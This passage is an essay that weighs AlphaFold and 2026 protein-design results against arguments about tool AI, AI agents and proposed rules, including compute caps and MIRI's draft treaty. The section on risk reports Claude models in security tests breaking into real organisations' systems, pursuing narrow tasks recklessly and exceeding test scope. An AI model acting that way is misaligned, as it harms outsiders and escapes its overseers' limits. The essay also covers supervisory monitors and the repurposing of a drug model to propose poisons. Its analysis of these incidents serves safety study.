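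Peter McCluskey, another reader, replied that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give to software. Drexler's report responds to a warning from MIRI that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might kidnap people for experiments. Drexler writes that cancer research consists of many separate jobs, including modelling cells, running trials and allocating money, and that law and ethics already require people to oversee much of it. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of this as one task for one system to learn.

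That now seems too confident. In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents whole research questions, and the agents at least completed the engineering. A hospital would still have to approve a trial, but nobody has to divide a research project into narrow services before giving it to an AI.

Drexler hoped people would use advanced services to prepare defences before anyone built a dangerous agent. But Dai thought Drexler's arguments showed only that agents would not arrive before the services, and that somebody could assemble an agent as soon as the services existed. Shah's best guess, however, was that long-term planning would prove especially hard. So far Dai's doubt looks justified, because companies already sell general agents that work for days, while nobody has a complete set of separate services.

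### How far does AlphaFold support the model?

AlphaFold 2 strongly supports what Drexler says about single services, though translation systems had already made the same point less dramatically.

AlphaFold gives only modest support to the claim that narrow services can be combined. Protein designers benefit from connecting it to other programs, and the combination is about as safe as its parts. McCluskey remarked that joining a robot car, a translator, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover didn't sound dangerous. Adding a good long-range planner to that list would change this assessment, but adding AlphaFold doesn't.

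AlphaFold 2 provides almost no evidence that services could cover everything. Suppose AlphaFold-like systems could handle 80% of the steps in technical work, with the gaps scattered at random. They could then complete only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of projects with six steps. Such systems are so useful now because people can fill the gaps, but comprehensive services would have to fill them without people.

In Drexler's model, some AI services build new ones. AlphaFold 2 is a product of that kind of work but can't do any of it. Confirming Drexler's larger claim would require AI to develop such systems itself, as DeepMind's team did, for one new problem after another.

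General agents are now the most likely to build many systems like AlphaFold. They already write code and run experiments, though the ones Owen and Bye tested were poor at inventing new training methods. If they improve, they might build a specialised network for every problem that has enough data, giving people the many narrow services Drexler described. But this would reverse the order he expected, in which the services come first and help people control the agents.

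## Would developers keep to narrow systems once general agents work?

People could accept that systems like AlphaFold 2 are safe and useful and still build general agents, because agents may earn more money or work better. This argument is older than AlphaFold. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in a discussion with Jaan Tallinn that advanced AI could be a tool instead of an agent. He developed the idea in an essay criticising the Singularity Institute (now MIRI).

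Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the driver the best one. It has no reason to trick anybody into taking that route. He thought most software works in two steps:

1. Work out which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data.
2. Show people the result.

An agent calculates which action to take and then carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually make the system display the result instead, and that a general AI built this way would be extremely useful and much safer. He expected general AI to work this way by default.

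AlphaFold 2 is even more clearly a tool than Google Maps, because it doesn't compare actions at all. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about a general tool AI, which would have to compare actions.

### Why tools might lose to agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues against Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen claims that agents are worth more economically to their owners and, separately, that they learn in ways that make them more intelligent.

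The economic claim is mostly about human delay, which limits how much AI can speed up a job, just as the slower steps did in the enzyme project. As AI gets faster, human delay takes up a larger share of the total time, so removing it speeds up the job more. If a job takes an AI 90 hours and its supervisor 10, removing the supervisor makes the job about 1.1 times as fast. If a new model does the AI's share in 9 hours, removing the supervisor makes the job about 2.1 times as fast.

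Human judgement may also stop adding value. In "advanced chess", where players consult computers, it was very valuable at first. From about 2007, players increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also usually want a result more than advice. A driver, for example, wants to reach the destination and settles for good directions.

The learning claim is less obvious. A system that chooses its own data can often learn more from the same amount. For example, a biologist might want to find, to within 0.1 °C, the temperature between 0 and 100 °C above which an enzyme fails. Testing at random temperatures would take about a thousand tests. A program that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs only ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Branwen cites similar theoretical results, in which the number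 of samples needed for an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε).

Branwen finds such choices at every level of AI. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on, and a training program can choose which examples to use next. Other programs choose the design of the network or run experiments in the outside world. AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

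Branwen also offers a proof, described in the essay as trivial, that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and just answer the question. This assumes, as Branwen admits, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also concerns only performance, so it doesn't show that an agent able to limit itself to answering questions will do so when its owner wants it to.

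### Which of these claims does AlphaFold count against?

AlphaFold 2 counts against a strong version of the learning claim, that a system must act in the world to become very good at anything difficult. It learned from an archive that other people had put together, and no agent of its time predicted protein structures nearly as well.

Branwen's claim is broader than that, and AlphaFold 2 fits it fairly well. The Evoformer uses attention, which gives more weight to some parts of a network's input than others, and Branwen counts this as a kind of action. DeepMind's training program also selected data by keeping only the network's most confident predictions. AlphaFold 2 therefore got several of the benefits that Branwen attributes to agency without being an agent in Ngo's sense. Choosing to give more weight to one row of a sequence alignment doesn't affect anybody, so Branwen could be right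 about much of the learning claim without AI being more dangerous as a result.

Branwen may still be right that an agent would have learned faster. Experimenters had mostly measured proteins that interested them or that formed crystals easily, and a system able to order its own measurements might have needed far fewer than 170,000 structures. This remains untested because nobody built such an agent to compare with AlphaFold 2.

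AlphaFold doesn't count against the economic claim either. AlphaFold 2 takes minutes to run, so letting it act by itself would save nobody any time. The rest of the project is slow, and companies would pay an agent to do that work.

Karnofsky was right that a tool could be extremely useful, but so far wrong that tools would be the default, since the leading companies all sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives much the same commercial reason as Branwen, that users want agents. It adds that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. AlphaFold is an exception, because AlphaFold 3 can do much more than AlphaFold 2 but is no more driven. The tendency must therefore depend on what the training rewards.

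### General models start designing proteins

Protein design is a good test of Branwen's argument because specialised models, a general model and a general agent running specialised models have all now done it.

In 2025 OpenAI was still building a specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro, which it described in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*. On 24 November 2026 the company announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design proteins using reasoning and code.

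The main experiment was designing minibinders, very small proteins that attach to a chosen target. A laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 designs based on GPT-6.2's work and found evidence of binding in 35, or 10.9%. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) lists 18 of these for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. GPT-6.2 proposed the three-dimensional shapes, but a specialised model called SolubleMPNN generated the amino-acid sequences, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, selected the candidates to make.

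This is an impressive result for a model not built for biology, but the sequences and the filtering may account for much of the success, so it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 could have done the whole job alone. In other tests, GPT-6 wrote the sequences itself for protein structures that people supplied, and those sequences worked much more often. For example, 85% of its designs for one target, MDM2, bound to it.

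General models are already ahead on some computer benchmarks. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), 43.7% of the designs by OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements of MotifBench, which tests the design of proteins around a specified structural feature, compared with 27.8% for the specialised model RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

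The weakest result was on AlphaFold's task, predicting a protein's structure from its sequence alone. Faisal reports that OpenAI's best internal model had an average TM-score of 0.38, against 0.93 for ESMFold2. The score runs from 0 to 1, and two proteins with the same overall fold usually score above 0.5. A general model that designs working proteins still can't predict structures as well as AlphaFold 2 did at CASP14 six years earlier.

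In August 2026, Anthropic instead had Claude run a whole protein design project. Vonk (2026) explains in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* that Claude itself chose which specialised models to install and use. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. One of the 16 targets gave no usable measurements, and Claude found binders for 14 of the other 15. Wilke (2026) reports in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* that 354 of 1,320 designs were binders.

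| Project | What did the designing | Share that bound |
|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion, 2023 | A specialised model, run by people | 19% |
| GPT-6.2, 2026 | A general model, with specialised models for sequences and filtering | 10.9% |
| Claude, 2026 | A general agent running specialised models | 26.8% |

These projects had different targets, and some proteins are much easier to bind than others. AlphaProteo, a specialised model that DeepMind announced in 2024, is a fairer comparison for GPT-6.2 because it was tested on the same five proteins, among others. DeepMind reported success rates of roughly 9% to 33% for those five.

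For a laboratory, these differences may not matter much. If every design has the same independent chance p of binding, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 26 designs at GPT-6.2's rate, 15 at RFdiffusion's and 10 at Claude's. Many laboratories would rather test 26 proteins than learn to run specialised software. A difficult target like TrkA would take many more designs.

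Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that Claude ran programs that protein designers use every day, including RFdiffusion3, ProteinMPNN and ESMFold, and had not suddenly learned protein physics. The main run used 12,500 H100 GPU hours, and Anthropic gave Claude about 30,000 tokens of instructions on how to conduct such a project. So people still supplied some of the expertise, but they could write it down once and let Claude apply it to every target.

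This supports Branwen's economic claim quite strongly, because Claude took over most of the work of the specialist who normally connects the programs. This is also a practical example of the "trivial proof", since an agent that can run ESMFold predicts structures at least as well as ESMFold does. But the agent needed the narrow systems, and better ones would make it more useful.

Developers have kept building narrow systems, though not exclusively. *ProteoCraft* (2026), which treats protein design as a search that proposes candidates and checks them, cites BoltzGen, PXDesign and two versions of BindCraft, all from the last few years. The original BindCraft runs AlphaFold 2 in reverse, repeatedly adjusting a sequence until AlphaFold 2 predicts that the protein will bind. Between 10% and 100% of its designs succeeded, depending on the target.

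### A risk that AlphaFold does not pose

General agents have also caused trouble that AlphaFold could not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them on the open internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to conceal anything.

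Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but in most of them the model had no chance to do such a thing. A test by the UK AI Security Institute is more informative about what happens when it has the chance. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

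The testers had asked the models to attack something and had turned off the safeguards that released models have, so the incidents don't show an AI seeking power for itself. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

That last fault matters for anyone who hopes to make general agents as safe as AlphaFold by giving them narrow tasks. Retrieving one protected file is a narrow task, but a general agent can use all its capabilities to do it. AlphaFold 2 is safe because the system itself is narrow. Even on a computer with internet access, it would only return coordinates.

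### Why a rule might be needed

Companies might build agents even if all of them would prefer a world with only tools. Suppose two companies have these payoffs, in invented units, with the first company's shown:

| | Rival keeps to tools | Rival builds an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to tools** | 3 | 1 |
| **Build an agent** | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, building an agent is worth one unit more. Both companies therefore build agents and get 2 each, though they would have had 3 each if both had kept to tools. A regulator could change this by fining any company it catches. If it catches a proportion d of offenders and fines them f, agents stop being worthwhile when

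d × f > 1

With a 50% chance of detection, any fine above 2 is enough. If inspectors catch only 10% of violations because they struggle to tell tools from agents, the fine has to exceed 10. A rule therefore depends on a boundary that someone can check, and recent proposals draw that boundary in quite different places.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Days after the 2024 Nobel announcements, he noted in *The Hopium Wars* that tool AI had just won the prize. He argued that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI, and that governments should allow any tool that meets safety standards.

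Tegmark's boundary depends on the quality of the safety standard behind it. AlphaFold 2 passes easily, but a general model that designs proteins is harder to judge because an inspector can't measure control directly. GPT-6.2 did what its operators asked in the protein experiments. But a company that had tested Claude only on proteins would have learned very little about what it might do on a real computer network.

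Anthony Aguirre, also of the Future of Life Institute, is more specific in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He reads AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the danger lies in systems that are strong in all three. He proposes stricter rules for systems that are strong in more of them. He would also cap training at 10²⁷ operations, whatever the system's purpose.

AlphaFold 2 is strong only in intelligence, and only in one domain. Its computing power can be estimated from the eleven days DeepMind spent training it on 128 processor cores, each capable of about 6 × 10¹³ operations a second:

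128 × 6 × 10¹³ × 950,000 seconds ≈ 7 × 10²¹ operations

That is an upper limit, since processors never run at full speed, and it is still more than 100,000 times below Aguirre's cap. GPT-6 is clearly strong in generality and intelligence, but its autonomy depends on how someone sets it up. The same model could answer one question about a protein or spend a week running a project. As Yudkowsky pointed out long ago, a planner may be one line of code away from an agent, so an inspector would have to examine how people use a model as well as the model itself.

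**Agency.** Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has proposed a system that would be general without being an agent. Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and call it Scientist AI. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions. It would not settle on one theory. It would weight each by how probable the data make it, so that

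P(answer) = sum over theories of P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)

AlphaFold 2 partly fits this description. It takes no actions, and it estimates how reliable its predictions are. But it contains no explicit theories and covers nothing outside its field. Scientist AI would need to model the whole world, including people, so AlphaFold's safety record gives little reason to trust Scientist AI. GPT-6 does not qualify as a Scientist AI because OpenAI trains it to carry out tasks. A Scientist AI could still help people design proteins by estimating how likely each candidate is to bind.

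It could also supervise agents, and the break-ins suggest how. Imagine that an agent in a security test is 95% sure it is in a simulation, where an attack would harm nobody. If the network is real, the attack has a 90% chance of doing harm. The overall chance of harm is

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%

A supervisor that blocked any action with more than a 1% chance of harm would stop the attack, even if it also thought the network was probably simulated. The models in Anthropic's incidents seem to have acted on the more likely theory, or the more convenient one. The obvious weakness is that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would work best and then taking it. Bengio and colleagues recognise this, so their proposal also needs rules about who may use the system and how.

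In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an end to all large training runs. He said he might allow one exception, for AIs trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train them on internet text and would have to stop training before the AIs began to talk or plan. He said he would drop the exception at once if it complicated the ban.

AlphaFold 2 fits this description almost perfectly, and GPT-6 fits no part of it. Specialised systems that contain a language model are harder to classify. *AMix-2* (2026) represents proteins and ordinary language in one model, so it can both reason about biology and design sequences. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro*, which predicts what a protein does, combines a protein model with the general language model Qwen3 and writes out its reasoning. Biologists would call both systems specialised, but Yudkowsky's rule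 would exclude BioReason-Pro and probably AMix-2.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that sets the limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require inspectors to monitor those above 10²², and restrict research that would make AI training more efficient.

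AlphaFold 2 would not have needed permission, because its training used fewer than 10²² operations and ran on 128 cores that, at full speed, are together about as powerful as eight H100s. OpenAI hasn't said how much computing it used to train GPT-6, but outside estimates put even GPT-4 well above 10²⁴ operations.

Some narrow systems exceed this limit, though. ESM3, a protein model from 2024 that BioReason-Pro uses, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train. For such cases, the treaty lets its oversight body make exceptions for fields it considers safe, and gives medical technology and self-driving cars as examples. So the computing limit also depends on judging what a system is for, which is what makes the other boundaries hard to enforce.

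### Three problems with exempting narrow AI

Even a clear boundary between narrow and general systems might not keep their uses separate. In Anthropic's protein project, the specialised models would have passed almost any of these tests, but the agent running them would not. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a general model was very good at reproducing published biological AI tools, so anyone with such a model could rebuild an exempt system, change it or connect it to something else. *LLMs as a planning overhang* makes a related objection to banning agents while encouraging tools, which is that somebody will build agents anyway and better tools will make those agents dangerous sooner. This is a stronger argument against tools that plan than against AlphaFold, which would help an agent only with molecules.

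Narrow systems can also do harm without any agency of their own, because people can use them for harmful ends. In 2022 researchers at the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed a program designed to avoid toxic molecules so that it searched for them instead. It proposed 40,000 candidate poisons in less than six hours.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI reflected this worry. It required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) Yudkowsky, who was concerned with AI taking over, treated biological training data as a reason for an exception. The order gave models trained on such data closer attention because people might misuse them. These positions can both be right,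 but neither threshold would cover every powerful biology model. *A multimodal foundation model for controllable protein generation and representation learning* introduces PoET-2, which has only 182 million parameters and, according to its developers, outperforms far larger models.

The other problem is what people would give up. A general model can take instructions in plain language, connect evidence from several fields and let a laboratory without specialists design its own proteins. Suppose a rule costs the world b a year in lost benefits for T years, and reduces the chance of a catastrophe of size L by q. It is worth having when

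q × L > b × T

If a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 10,000 years of those benefits, a ten-year rule is worth adopting if it reduces the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. Yudkowsky and Soares think the reduction would be enormous, so for them the lost benefits hardly matter. Someone who doubts that general agents could cause such a catastrophe, or that the rule would stop them, could reasonably reject the rule. AlphaFold affects this calculation mainly by lowering b, because people lose less by giving up general systems when narrow ones can do more.

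### Has MIRI given narrow AI a new role?

In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that a stronger AlphaFold would be just as safe as AlphaFold 2 but too weak for a pivotal act. He and his colleagues are now willing to let people keep systems of this kind, which is consistent with that view. The exceptions in the *Time* article and the treaty depend only on such systems being safe, which Yudkowsky had always accepted. Under both proposals, governments would track chips and stop large training runs to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, so no narrow system would have to do it.

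MIRI's researchers mostly asked in 2021 whether narrow AI could save the world, and now they mostly ask which AI people could safely keep if governments saved it instead. Their treatment of politics has changed more. Yudkowsky had dismissed Ngo's idea of monitoring dangerous AI projects as politically unrealistic, but the draft treaty proposes something very similar, led by the United States and China. Yudkowsky may support a worldwide ban simply because he thinks every other plan is worse, not because he has become optimistic about governments.

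Narrow AI could still help indirectly. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using biotechnology to make people more intelligent, so that somebody has a better chance of working out how to align a superintelligence. Models like AlphaFold might speed up that research. This would be a more important role than any Yudkowsky gave them in 2021, but it is an inference from the plan, and he has not claimed it for AlphaFold. Progress would also be slow, because predicting the shape of a brain protein is only a very small part of making a scientist more intelligent.
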